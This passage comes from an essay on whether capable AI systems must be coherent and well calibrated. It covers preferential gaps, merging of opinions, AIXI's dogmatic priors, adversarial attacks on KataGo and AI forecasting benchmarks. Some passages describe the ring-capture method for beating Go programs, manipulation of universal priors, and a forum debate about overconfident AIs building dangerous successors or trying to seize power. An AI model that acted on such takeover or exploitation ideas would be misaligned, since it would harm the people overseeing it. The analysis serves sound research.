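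Thornley thinks a capable AI might not satisfy this assumption, which is called completeness. He imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But she may still have no preference, because the two things are too different to compare so finely. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps can't be maximizing expected utility, because it would then lack a preference only when the egg and the album had equal utility, and the extra dollar would make the egg's utility higher.

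A gap can cost the agent money. Suppose it swaps the egg and a dollar for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. It doesn't consider what it gets in either swap worse than what it gives up, but it ends up a dollar poorer. Its preferences allowed these swaps but didn't require them, unlike those of the traveller who strictly prefers each new city to the last. Thornley suggests that the agent could refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would then keep the album rather than swap it for the egg alone. He proves that an agent can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead.

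Such an agent would never choose a dominated option, so there is no obvious reason optimization would remove the gaps in its preferences. If Thornley is right, powerful AIs don't have to maximize expected utility.

However, the policy may hide most of the difference from an observer who sees only the AI's choices. Suppose an AI gives grants to two similar villages and has a preferential gap between a well and a school roof, so that adding $1,000 to one option wouldn't make the AI prefer it.

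| | What it chooses | What it turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, first village | a well | a roof, with $1,000 left over |
| Tuesday, second village | a roof | a well, with $1,000 left over |
| Total | a well and a roof | a well and a roof, with $2,000 left over |

Neither choice is wrong by itself, but together they waste $2,000. To avoid this, the AI has to apply Thornley's policy to both days together. If it chose the well on Monday, it must take the well and the $1,000 on Tuesday. It then looks to us like an agent that prefers wells. As it makes more choices of this kind, we will see fewer of its gaps. Thornley's objection shows that we can't derive expected utility maximization from a theorem, but it leaves few violations we could predict.

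It also leaves the argument largely intact where beliefs are concerned, because Thornley accepts that Dutch book arguments constrain credences.

### How strong the pressure is

An agent may stay incoherent even if its incoherence causes losses. Grace describes agents as being under pressure to become coherent, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) sets out what has to happen before this pressure changes an agent from within. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, which may be hidden in the relations between thousands of preferences. The likely loss has to be big enough to be worth its attention. The agent has to respond by becoming more consistent, rather than deciding that losing the money must be good because each trade that led to the loss was good. It also has to be able to change its own preferences. Grace concludes that the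 pressure exists but, for all we know, is often too weak to matter. She notes that people are still inconsistent about the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, though she adds that computers have sometimes quickly achieved things that took our species that long.

Grace also explains why the pressure to become coherent doesn't disappear when we can rationalize an agent's behaviour. In AI Impacts' earlier essay, an assistant AI offers $5 a week for a gym membership for its user. It then agrees to pay $7 for one that includes morning classes, and accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes that its user can't attend. We could say that the AI just likes agreeing to things. But suppose it has three separate preferences, for a membership, for a better membership and for keeping the money, and gives them different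 weights in each comparison. Then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change, however we interpret its behaviour. So the third premise can be true even if an outside observer can't see the incoherence that optimization is removing.

Optimization has other things to do besides removing incoherence. The effort spent on making an AI's preferences consistent could go into teaching it to recognize fraud, which is a much more common way to lose money than a money pump. A cycle of preferences costs nothing if nobody ever offers the right trades in the right order. Company boards are a familiar example. Suppose three directors rank three plans like this:

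| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | X | Y | Z |
| Second director | Y | Z | X |
| Third director | Z | X | Y |

If two of a board's three members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, then majority voting gives the board circular preferences. In principle, a clever supplier could charge the board for each switch to an option it prefers until it was back where it started. Companies compete hard but still let their boards vote, presumably because this rarely happens or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk.

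The risk could grow when other agents are better at finding such cycles. *Agency and Coherence* argues that the pressure against incoherence increases once there is a population of coherent agents. Without coherent agents, situations in which incoherence leads to losses arise only by chance, but coherent agents have a reason to create them. An AI that deals mainly with people might therefore avoid losses from inconsistencies that other AIs would exploit.

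Repairing an inconsistency can also make things worse by the agent's own standards. Suppose an AI with the circular preferences about cities builds a successor with all its preferences except the one for Berkeley over San Jose. The successor prefers San Jose to San Francisco and San Francisco to Berkeley, so it must prefer San Jose to Berkeley, and it will pay to travel from Berkeley to San Jose. The original AI still prefers Berkeley to San Jose, so it thinks its successor is paying to make things worse. The same problem arises whichever preference the original AI removes.

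These drawbacks make partial repair more likely than perfect coherence. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* doubts that training will produce agents with a single fixed utility function. A commenter on the post expects agents to resolve the conflicts they notice among the things they care about most, but not to become utility maximizers in everything, because they would have to change themselves in ways that their existing preferences oppose. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* makes the same point by asking whether you would take a pill that turned you into an expected utility maximizer with one simple utility function.

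Some people expect intelligence to make agents less coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) compares animals, people, organizations and machine learning models, and finds that the smarter ones tend to be less coherent. But his "hot mess" includes agents whose goals change over time, and an agent can change its goals without violating any axiom at any one moment. Researchers at Anthropic later developed the idea by distinguishing failures in which a model consistently does the wrong thing from failures in which its results vary between attempts. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies that one of their results provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems. Neither Sohl-Dickstein's study nor Anthropic's directly tests Yudkowsky's claim, since an agent could become less consistent overall while eliminating every violation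 that people could predict and exploit.

These objections still leave a weaker but useful version of Yudkowsky's conclusion. We should expect optimization to remove inconsistencies that are easy to notice, easy to fix and harmful to keep, in situations like those the AI has often met.

### What the two arguments achieve together

The argument about behaviour can't settle the parking meter case by itself because, as Ngo objects, any record of behaviour is coherent under some prior. The argument about beliefs answers this objection by restricting what the AI can believe. Suppose we think there is one chance in a million that the next coin will release $10, and the AI is efficient relative to us about parking meters. Then it can't have a credence of one half. If its credence matches ours, putting in a $1 coin has an expected return of a thousandth of a cent. We can therefore predict, before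 seeing the AI do anything, that it will keep the coin if it wants only money. Yudkowsky's claim now rules out some behaviour, which it didn't do when the AI's beliefs were unrestricted.

However, the two arguments don't give us independent reasons for confidence. The AI at the meter had no reason to correct its prior, so we had to assume that its owner or its training would do so. That assumption is a form of the premise to which Yudkowsky gave 75 per cent. If nothing has optimized the AI to do well in the world, we lose our reason to expect coherent choices and much of our reason to trust its beliefs.

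Even together, these arguments let us infer little about what the AI wants. Shah thinks there are good reasons to expect a good reasoner to use probability theory, but not much reason to expect it to have preferences about outcomes. One of his examples is an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A. It might have an excellent model of the world, but the model wouldn't affect its behaviour. We couldn't exploit this agent either, because it has nothing that it minds losing.

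The argument about beliefs doesn't apply to preferences. If we know why a parking meter won't pay out, an AI with our evidence can learn this too, and then it has a reason to change its estimate. But if the AI likes the sound of coins dropping into a meter, it can understand perfectly why we find this pointless and still have made no mistake that it would want to correct.

The same applies to how the AI distinguishes outcomes. It could agree with us about every fact of a circular taxi ride and still care about the ride itself, just as an agent that dreads regret could pay both cents at the Allais switch. Training that rewards profit is unlikely to produce a taste for such rides, but we infer this from what we know about the training, not from the AI's superior knowledge of the world.

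## Reasons a capable AI might still hold worse beliefs than ours

The AI at the parking meter stopped after $32 if it began with a credence of one in a billion that the meter would never pay, but it never stopped if it began with a credence of zero. In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that shows how general this contrast is. It is one of the best reasons to expect that an AI with plenty of evidence will end up with sensible beliefs wherever it started, but it has a condition that an AI might not meet.

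### When evidence brings two reasoners together

Suppose two reasoners have different priors and conditionalize on the same endless stream of data. The theorem assumes that whenever the first reasoner gives a possibility positive credence, the second does too. It follows that the first reasoner must be certain that they will come to agree about the future, in the sense that the largest difference between their credences in any claim about the rest of the stream will shrink to zero. If the assumption also holds in the other direction, the second reasoner must be certain of this too. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, says less formally that rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree, given enough common data.

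QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, follows a sceptic and an optimist who watch someone flip a biased coin. Before the first flip, the sceptic has a credence of about 0.11 in heads and the optimist about 0.89. The coin really lands heads 65 per cent of the time. After 600 flips, the sceptic's credence that the next flip will be heads is about 0.635 and the optimist's is about 0.647. They take longer to agree about the distant future. After the same 600 flips, there is still a claim about the coin's long-run frequency on which their credences differ by 0.23. (Strictly, a different theorem guarantees agreement when the coin has one fixed bias, but the pattern is the same.)

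The theorem also applies if we replace one of the two reasoners with the process that produces the data. The other reasoner's predictions will then converge on the real chances, as long as its prior gave some credence to everything that had any chance of happening.

If an agent's prior gives the truth zero credence, more data won't help. Conditionalization multiplies the credence in each hypothesis by a number that depends on how well the hypothesis predicted the data, and any multiple of zero is zero. Suppose a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time, and an agent considers two hypotheses, that the figure is 30 per cent and that it is 75 per cent. If the agent starts with zero credence in the second, that credence will stay at zero however many tosses it sees.

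| Starting credence in the true hypothesis | After 20 flips, 15 of them heads | After 40 flips, 30 heads | After 60 flips, 45 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.005 | 0.967 | over 0.9999 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that starts with a credence of one in a million catches up within 60 flips. The agent in the bottom row will always think the next flip has a 30 per cent chance of heads. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the theorem's assumption is essentially necessary, so a better proof wouldn't extend the theorem to this agent.

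It is easy to accidentally give the truth a credence of zero by never thinking of it. QuantEcon describes an agent who believes that nature chose one of two processes permanently at the start, when nature really makes a new choice every time. An AI would make the same mistake if it inspected parts from a factory with two machines and assumed that the whole shipment came from one of them, when each part really came from a machine picked at random. It would become nearly certain of whichever machine's output looks more like the mixture, and its forecasts would stay wrong.

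The theorem also shares a limitation with Dawid's. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the theorem, on its usual Bayesian reading, concerns only what a Bayesian believes, so an AI's certainty that its opinions will converge with ours isn't evidence that they will. We also can't always find out by testing the AI. According to *Merging and testing opinions*, when experts may misrepresent what they know, a test can reject their opinions only in settings where the data would bring Bayesians to agree.

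### An ideal reasoner that never explores

An obvious remedy is to give some credence to everything. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed treating each hypothesis as a computer program that produces the observations, and giving every program a positive weight, with shorter programs getting more. The result is called a universal prior. If some program can generate a sequence of zeros and ones, a reasoner that uses a universal prior to predict the sequence will make only a limited number of mistakes. The limit depends on the length of the shortest such program, and the choice of programming language affects the limit only by a constant.

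Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this result doesn't carry over from predicting to acting. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter had defined fifteen years earlier. AIXI starts with a universal prior over every environment that a computer could simulate, conditionalizes perfectly, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it, but people have used it as a model of perfect intelligence. Leike and Hutter prove that an unlucky choice of universal prior can stop AIXI from ever trying anything new.

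Their "dogmatic prior" can be built around any habit that a computer could follow. It gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the habit but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. It shares the rest among all other environments. As long as the agent keeps to the habit, the punishing environment predicts exactly the same observations as a normal one, so the agent's credence in the punishment never changes.

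For example, suppose an AI always orders from the same supplier and earns an average reward of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its credence is 10/11 that ordering from anyone else would ruin it permanently.

| | If switching means ruin (credence 10/11) | If it doesn't (credence 1/11) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the supplier | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Try another | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.09 |

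The AI stays where it is, even if the supplier next door would have given it the maximum reward. It would experiment only if its expected reward fell below about 0.09. Leike and Hutter describe another case, in which AIXI earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it get only a third of the digits right, when it could get half of them right by guessing.

This agent would pass many of the tests we might give it. It is coherent and gives every computable possibility some credence. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI also learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour correctly, so its forecasts about the supplier it uses will be excellent. But it is wrong about what would happen if it acted differently, and it never generates evidence about that.

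The result also makes Ngo's remark about pathological priors precise. If an agent cares only about a finite period, Leike and Hutter can take *any* behavior during that period and construct a universal prior under which it is the only optimal one. So we can't give coherence any content just by requiring an AI to keep an open mind about everything. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another bad prior, the "Gödel prior", under which a limited version of AIXI takes no actions at all.

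Leike and Hutter think that the priors they construct should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. One could require the programming language to be easy to translate to and from some standard language, but then someone has to choose the standard. A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore even when it expects to do worse by exploring. One such agent, called BayesExp, eventually does as well on average as possible, whichever universal prior it starts with. But it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, so an owner might prefer an AI that doesn't explore this way.

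Unlike AIXI, ordinary AI systems have evidence from other people's experience. An AI that has read about thousands of firms changing suppliers without being ruined has good reason to doubt that changing suppliers would ruin it. It could still believe that the punishment applied only to it, but training on other people's experience would not support that belief.

### Certainty about reaching the truth

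The philosopher Gordon Belot objects in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) that convergence theorems force a Bayesian to be certain of reaching the truth, even on problems where failure is, in one mathematical sense, the typical result.

Suppose a light is red or green each day. An agent thinks it equally likely that the light will one day turn green for good or that a fair coin will decide its colour every day for ever. A long enough run of green days will raise the agent's credence in "green for good" above one half, and a single red day will bring it back down. If each green spell lasts as long as the light's entire history up to that point, and is followed by a single red day, the agent will keep changing its mind for ever. But it was certain from the start that nothing like this would happen, because both of its hypotheses gave such a pattern zero probability.

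However long the record is, some continuation would make the agent change its mind again. Topology has its own way of distinguishing large sets of sequences from small ones, and by that standard, this is enough to make the sequences that keep misleading the agent typical.

But topology is a doubtful guide to what we should expect. In the same topological sense, the proportion of heads in a typical sequence of coin flips never settles down to one half, yet we still expect it to do so for a fair coin. Elga replies differently in *Bayesian Humility* (2016), pointing out that the theorems assume credences in infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities add up in the same way as credences in finitely many do. Some Bayesians reject this assumption, so they are free to doubt that they will reach the truth.

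Belot's criticism is mostly about the infinite long run, so it gives us little reason to expect a particular mistake from an AI next year.

### A prior that others could manipulate

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a stranger problem with universal priors in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016). Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere was using a universal prior to make important decisions. They would then have a reason to influence those decisions by controlling their universe's output. They could copy the real observations for long enough that the program simulating them earned a high credence, and then make a false prediction when it would benefit them.

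The honest explanation may not always get more weight, because a program that simulates our physics also has to specify where in our universe the observations come from, which makes it longer. Christiano suggested that the beings could specify this with a shorter description by concentrating on places where somebody was about to make an important decision.

One reply is that the manipulators would get few chances. A program that makes a confident false prediction loses its credence, and a universal prior limits the total number of mistakes. This is reassuring if the AI makes many small decisions, but much less so if one bad prediction could do lasting harm.

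A second reply is that no real AI could reason like this. To use a universal prior, it would have to run every possible program, including simulations of entire universes. A reasoner with limited computing power has to rely on hypotheses it can test with little computation, and these don't include universes full of schemers. I find this reply convincing for any AI we could build by current methods. But it leaves us without a standard, because the universal prior was supposed to describe what a perfect reasoner would believe.

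### Whether an AI would notice its own overconfidence

Even an AI with a good prior has to find out when it is wrong. Hua argues in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that early transformative AIs, the first ones powerful enough to reshape society, may be overconfident, and that this could be disastrous. Such an AI might sincerely want to help us and still build a dangerous successor because it was too sure its safety plan would work. It wouldn't know it was overconfident, so looking inside it for signs of deception might reveal nothing.

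In the long argument that followed the post, a commenter abbreviated as JG replied that a dangerous agent would notice its overconfidence "after some small number of experiences" and work out how to correct it. Building a more capable AI takes a lot of research, which involves constantly choosing between approaches and learning which ones fail. An AI that was overconfident about everything would keep wasting effort on approaches that didn't work. The correction also takes almost no effort, since the AI only has to lower its confidence.

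Another commenter, FS, pointed out that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated. Calibration is useful, but an agent might do better by working on other useful things. FS expected the first dangerous agents to notice their overconfidence, but thought they might not be able to fix it without damaging their other abilities.

FS agreed that on any particular class of questions, an AI could become epistemically efficient relative to us. Suppose it wants to predict blood test results from patients' symptoms. It can collect old medical records, compare its predictions with the results, and build a model that corrects its errors. But FS listed three situations in which the first dangerous AIs might not do this:

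- The truth costs the AI more to observe than it costs us. This could happen where checking an answer requires good eyesight or a sense of space, if the AI's are worse than ours.
- People can spot a pattern from fewer examples. Someone who looks at an animated map of the data may quickly notice a region where the AI's predictions go wrong.
- The AI could have calibrated itself but never spent the effort. This may not matter until the world changes and a neglected question suddenly affects many others.

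FS put the chance at "Maybe 30%" that the first AIs capable of dangerous things would need many more examples than people do, and so be much worse at learning from their mistakes. FS's examples of dangerous things included building a more capable successor, major biological engineering and covering the Sahara with solar panels.

JG accepted that an AI might make poor predictions where it had little data, but thought this was a different problem from being overconfident about everything. Correcting the general overconfidence may not fix the predictions made with little data. Suppose an AI is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent sure its code will work, but only 40 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent sure a ten-year plan will work. It gets thousands of results for its code and none yet for its plans. If it learns to say 70 per cent instead of 90 on every subject, it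 will be perfectly calibrated about code but still 30 percentage points too confident about the plans, and it won't have any evidence of this for ten years.

Hua also doubted that developers would correct overconfidence just because it was easy to do. He thought current models were already overconfident, and drew on another person's suggestion about how training might cause this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and the training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that succeeded. If it took a reckless step and succeeded anyway, the training may strengthen the recklessness too. After many successes, the model may act as though its decisions were always right.

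An AI could also come under pressure to stay overconfident. One participant imagined a well-calibrated AI that concludes its developer can't safely keep building more powerful systems. A developer that doesn't want to hear this may retrain the AI until it agrees to carry on, and that training could easily make the AI's forecasts worse.

On the other side, one commenter expected overconfidence to limit the damage an AI could do, because it would attempt plans that were disastrous for itself. The first AIs to try to seize power might overestimate their chances and fail partway through. Another compared staying overconfident to keeping up a lie, since all the evidence from the real world contradicts it. A commenter called Buck took an intermediate position. He thought an AI able to take over could probably deal with its own overconfidence, but earlier, weaker AIs might make mistakes that affected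 what happened later.

Hua suggested using forecasting questions to measure the problem, but he doubted there would be enough data to train against it. He also worried that an AI could become good at forecasting world events and still misjudge its own work. A reader replied that an AI could practise on a much wider range of predictions, such as how a patient's illness will develop or whether a change to a program will make its tests fail. This would produce more feedback, but none about plans whose results arrive too late to learn from, including the decisions that most concerned Hua.

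Most of the thread was about how dangerous overconfidence is, which it left unsettled. But the two sides agreed more than they seemed to about when to trust an AI's beliefs. Neither expected a capable AI to keep making frequent, visible mistakes that were easy to fix, and both thought it might still make errors where feedback was scarce.

### Superhuman Go programs that people can beat

Go programs have had about as much feedback as any AI could get. KataGo learned by playing millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner, and it plays far better than any human. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary, a program that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of their games, even with KataGo running at superhuman strength. The adversary had learned to lead KataGo into one particular kind of mistake rather than to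 play Go well.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The adversary lets KataGo surround some of its stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The adversary then starts to surround the ring from the outside. KataGo could easily save the ring, but it plays elsewhere and responds too late.

People can learn this method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. When KataGo neglects the ring, it overestimates its chances of winning, and anyone who knows the method can predict this error. In these positions, KataGo isn't epistemically efficient relative to an amateur who knows the method, even though it would beat every professional.

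In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the weakness. Some worked against known attacks, so the researchers trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that people constructed to show the attack | 91% |
| Many rounds of training against new adversaries | 81% |
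| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. A person who had lost a few games this way would probably understand the general idea and start watching for rings. The programs seem instead to have learned to recognize particular examples, which is the weakness FS refers to when comparing how people and AIs learn.

Go programs may be a poor guide to more general systems, because KataGo can't study a lost game, discuss it with anyone or read a paper about its own mistakes. An AI that could do these things might repair itself more thoroughly. The mistake was also hard to find: strong players had used Go programs for years before another program, trained specifically to beat KataGo, showed how reliably such programs could be beaten. Until then, anyone who disagreed with KataGo about a position would have been wise to assume that KataGo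 was right.

Only someone who had searched for the errors, or learned about them from someone who had, could have predicted them. KataGo's good record in ordinary games was little evidence of how it would play in positions that an opponent had deliberately set up. Assuming that KataGo's beliefs were at least as good as ours would also have led us to explain the losses wrongly. An observer who knew that the ring was in danger, and assumed that KataGo knew it too, would have had to conclude that KataGo wanted to lose.

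### Questions that no outcome settles

The errors above all concern things we could check. But for some questions, it isn't clear what it would mean for an AI to be better calibrated than we are. Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.9 that it is wrong to boil lobsters alive, and ours is 0.4. We may disagree partly about whether lobsters feel pain, and biologists could find evidence about that. But we may also disagree about how much a lobster's pain matters. Nobody will ever observe the answer, so we can't compute a Brier score or count how many of the AI's 0.9 judgements turned out true.

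We could still defer to the AI about ethics. The definition of epistemic efficiency refers only to what *you* would expect after hearing the AI's estimate, so you can regard an AI as efficient about ethics if you trust it enough. But you couldn't base that trust on its record in ethics. You would have to argue that an AI that reasons well about medicine and engineering also reasons well about right and wrong, or judge its arguments for yourself. We could ask it to predict what people would believe after long reflection, and one day check the prediction, but those people might still be wrong.

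Anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that you exist or are in a particular situation, raises a different difficulty. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, an experimenter puts someone to sleep and tosses a fair coin. He wakes her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, giving her a drug in between so that she forgets the first waking. Philosophers disagree about what her credence in heads should be when she wakes. Some say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake up. Others say 1/3, because only a third of such wakings follow heads.

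We can run this experiment as often as we like and look at the coin every time. Suppose it lands heads in 50 of 100 runs.

| How we count | Total | Followed heads | Calibrated credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once for each experiment | 100 | 50 | 1/2 |
| Once for each waking | 150 | 50 | 1/3 |

Someone could toss a coin, then run one copy of an AI after heads and two after tails. Asked for its credence in heads, the AI could answer 1/2 or 1/3, and each answer is perfectly calibrated under one way of counting and badly calibrated under the other. More experiments won't help us choose between them. If the AI reported 1/3, an observer who favoured 1/2 would think its estimate was predictably too low, while an observer who favoured 1/3 would find nothing to correct.

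## How well calibrated AI systems are compared with people

Once a question is resolved, we can score an AI's forecast against a person's. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could no longer statistically distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. Calibration is only one part of accuracy, and forecasting tournaments seldom publish separate figures for it. Researchers have measured calibration more directly by asking AI systems how sure they are of their own answers and work, and they usually find overconfidence.

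### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is an ongoing test with 500 new yes-or-no questions about the future every two weeks. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, a program uses public data to generate 250 "dataset questions", such as whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher a year from now. The other 250, the "market questions", come from prediction platforms, where a crowd has already put a probability on the answer, often by betting. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Entrants on the main leaderboard can use any tools they like and see the crowd's probability, or price, from about ten days before their forecasts are due.

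The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, so they and the newest AI systems have no questions in common. Comparing raw Brier scores would favour whichever group got easier questions. The institute therefore adjusts each score for difficulty, which it measures on market questions by the market's squared error. Suppose one forecaster has a squared error of 0.20 on a question where the market's was 0.25, and another has 0.04 where the market's was 0.01. The second has the better raw score, but the first beat the market by 0.05, while the second did worse than it by 0.03. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from all the forecasters' results, allowing for how good each forecaster is.

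In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. (Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25.) The gap was still about as wide in early 2026, when *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gave the figures as 0.086 and 0.103. The paper also introduced the Brier Index, which subtracts the square root of the Brier score from 1 and multiplies the result by 100, so perfect forecasts get 100 and always answering 50 per cent gets 50. On this scale the superforecasters had 70.6 and the best AI systems 67.9.

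By July the gap had nearly closed. For each leading system, the institute calculated how likely a gap as large as the observed one would be if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate.

| Developer | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

None of these p-values is small enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either. A p-value of 0.14 could well occur if the system were slightly worse. The Forecasting Research Institute says that the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Its evidence is stronger for dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard. On market questions, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above them.

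### Whether the superforecasters got a fair race

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison end in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its main points are sound. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In practice they discuss questions in teams, which experiments have found to be more accurate than individuals. Good Judgment also points out that some of the market questions resemble dataset questions, such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record.

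When the institute surveyed superforecasters, one pointed out that with many AI systems entering every two weeks, one of them would eventually beat the human score by luck, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

The human score is also imprecise. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, notes that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have been resolved. On those, their average squared error was 0.0173 lower than the market's, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.0016 to 0.0354. Superforecasters could therefore be barely better than the market or much better, and an AI that matched the middle of that range could still be well behind them. The published index can also mislead. On market questions, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made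 no new forecasts, because the questions resolved in the meantime were harder on average.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026, which should remove the need to compare answers across two years. Good Judgment expects this to be only a temporary fix unless the forecasters can also work in teams and update their forecasts.

### Forecasters who can see the market price

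Entrants see a market price, so they can do well on market questions by copying it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. If the price is well calibrated, an entrant that copies it will be well calibrated too, even if it knows nothing about the subject.

The institute has also run its own basic AI models with and without the price, and Dominus compares the results.

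| Forecaster, market questions only | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50 per cent | 50 |
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

These basic models can't look up news, so the second row is weak evidence of what a system with a search engine could do. But when they were given the price, they did worse than they would have by repeating it.

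Dominus then tested all 527 entries with enough resolved questions against the market. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Dominus estimated that about 90 entries might be as accurate as the market. If all 90 were, chance alone would make about two of them appear to beat it without the correction. Two did, Cassi's system (uncorrected p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (uncorrected p = 0.017).

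Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks before. That argument works for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its standard before anyone knew their scores. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it had come top of a long list on much the same data.

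The test was also harder than Dominus's summary suggests. It compared forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, but entrants were shown a price that was ten days older and less accurate. An entrant could have improved on that price and still lost to the newer one. The preprint *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for general-purpose models, and finds that larger and newer ones did no better in this respect.

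Good Judgment describes a smaller test by the Financial Times on forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better than both. Before a cut in September 2025, they put its probability at 100 per cent, while the market put it in the low 90s. That forecast earned them a perfect score, but a single success can't show that 100 per cent was the right credence, because someone who was always certain would have scored just as well.

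An AI that matches the market may know much more than any one person, but it has not shown that its beliefs are better than those of someone who can look up the market price.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots compete against its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their track records. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts, so they can't copy them. Both groups answer the same questions in the same season, and in the 2025 rounds the Pros could read and discuss one another's forecasts. These conditions address several of Good Judgment's complaints about ForecastBench.

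Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the ten Pros into another. A score of zero means that the teams were equally accurate, and a score of −20 means, roughly, that the bots gave what happened a probability 18 per cent lower than the Pros did.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
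| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

Metaculus reported that in mid-2025 every Pro beat every bot. By the spring of 2026 the Pros' lead had almost disappeared, and with 99 questions it was too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.247). The Pros did better on 64 per cent of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still finished above every bot, although Metaculus warns that luck affects individual rankings more than the team result.

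AIs have done better still in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the summer contest, AIs came first, second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the questions cover only about the next four months.

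In a 2023 forecasting tournament, GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.20 and the human forecasters' was 0.07 (lower is better), according to a study quoted in the comments on *Are language models good at making predictions?*. GPT-4 did about as well as someone who always answered 50 per cent.

### What the tournaments show about calibration

A forecaster with better information can match or beat one who is better calibrated. Ana, whose rain forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 were perfectly calibrated, had a Brier score of 0.16. Suppose an AI has better weather data and can sort the days into two equally large groups, one with rain 90 per cent of the time and the other with rain 10 per cent of the time, but gives underconfident forecasts of 0.65 for the first group and 0.35 for the second. Its forecasts are 25 percentage points out in each group, yet it scores 0.1525 and beats Ana. Since AI systems can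 read far more than any person, they may have caught up with superforecasters partly by having more information, while being worse calibrated. Scores like those on ForecastBench can't show whether this happened.

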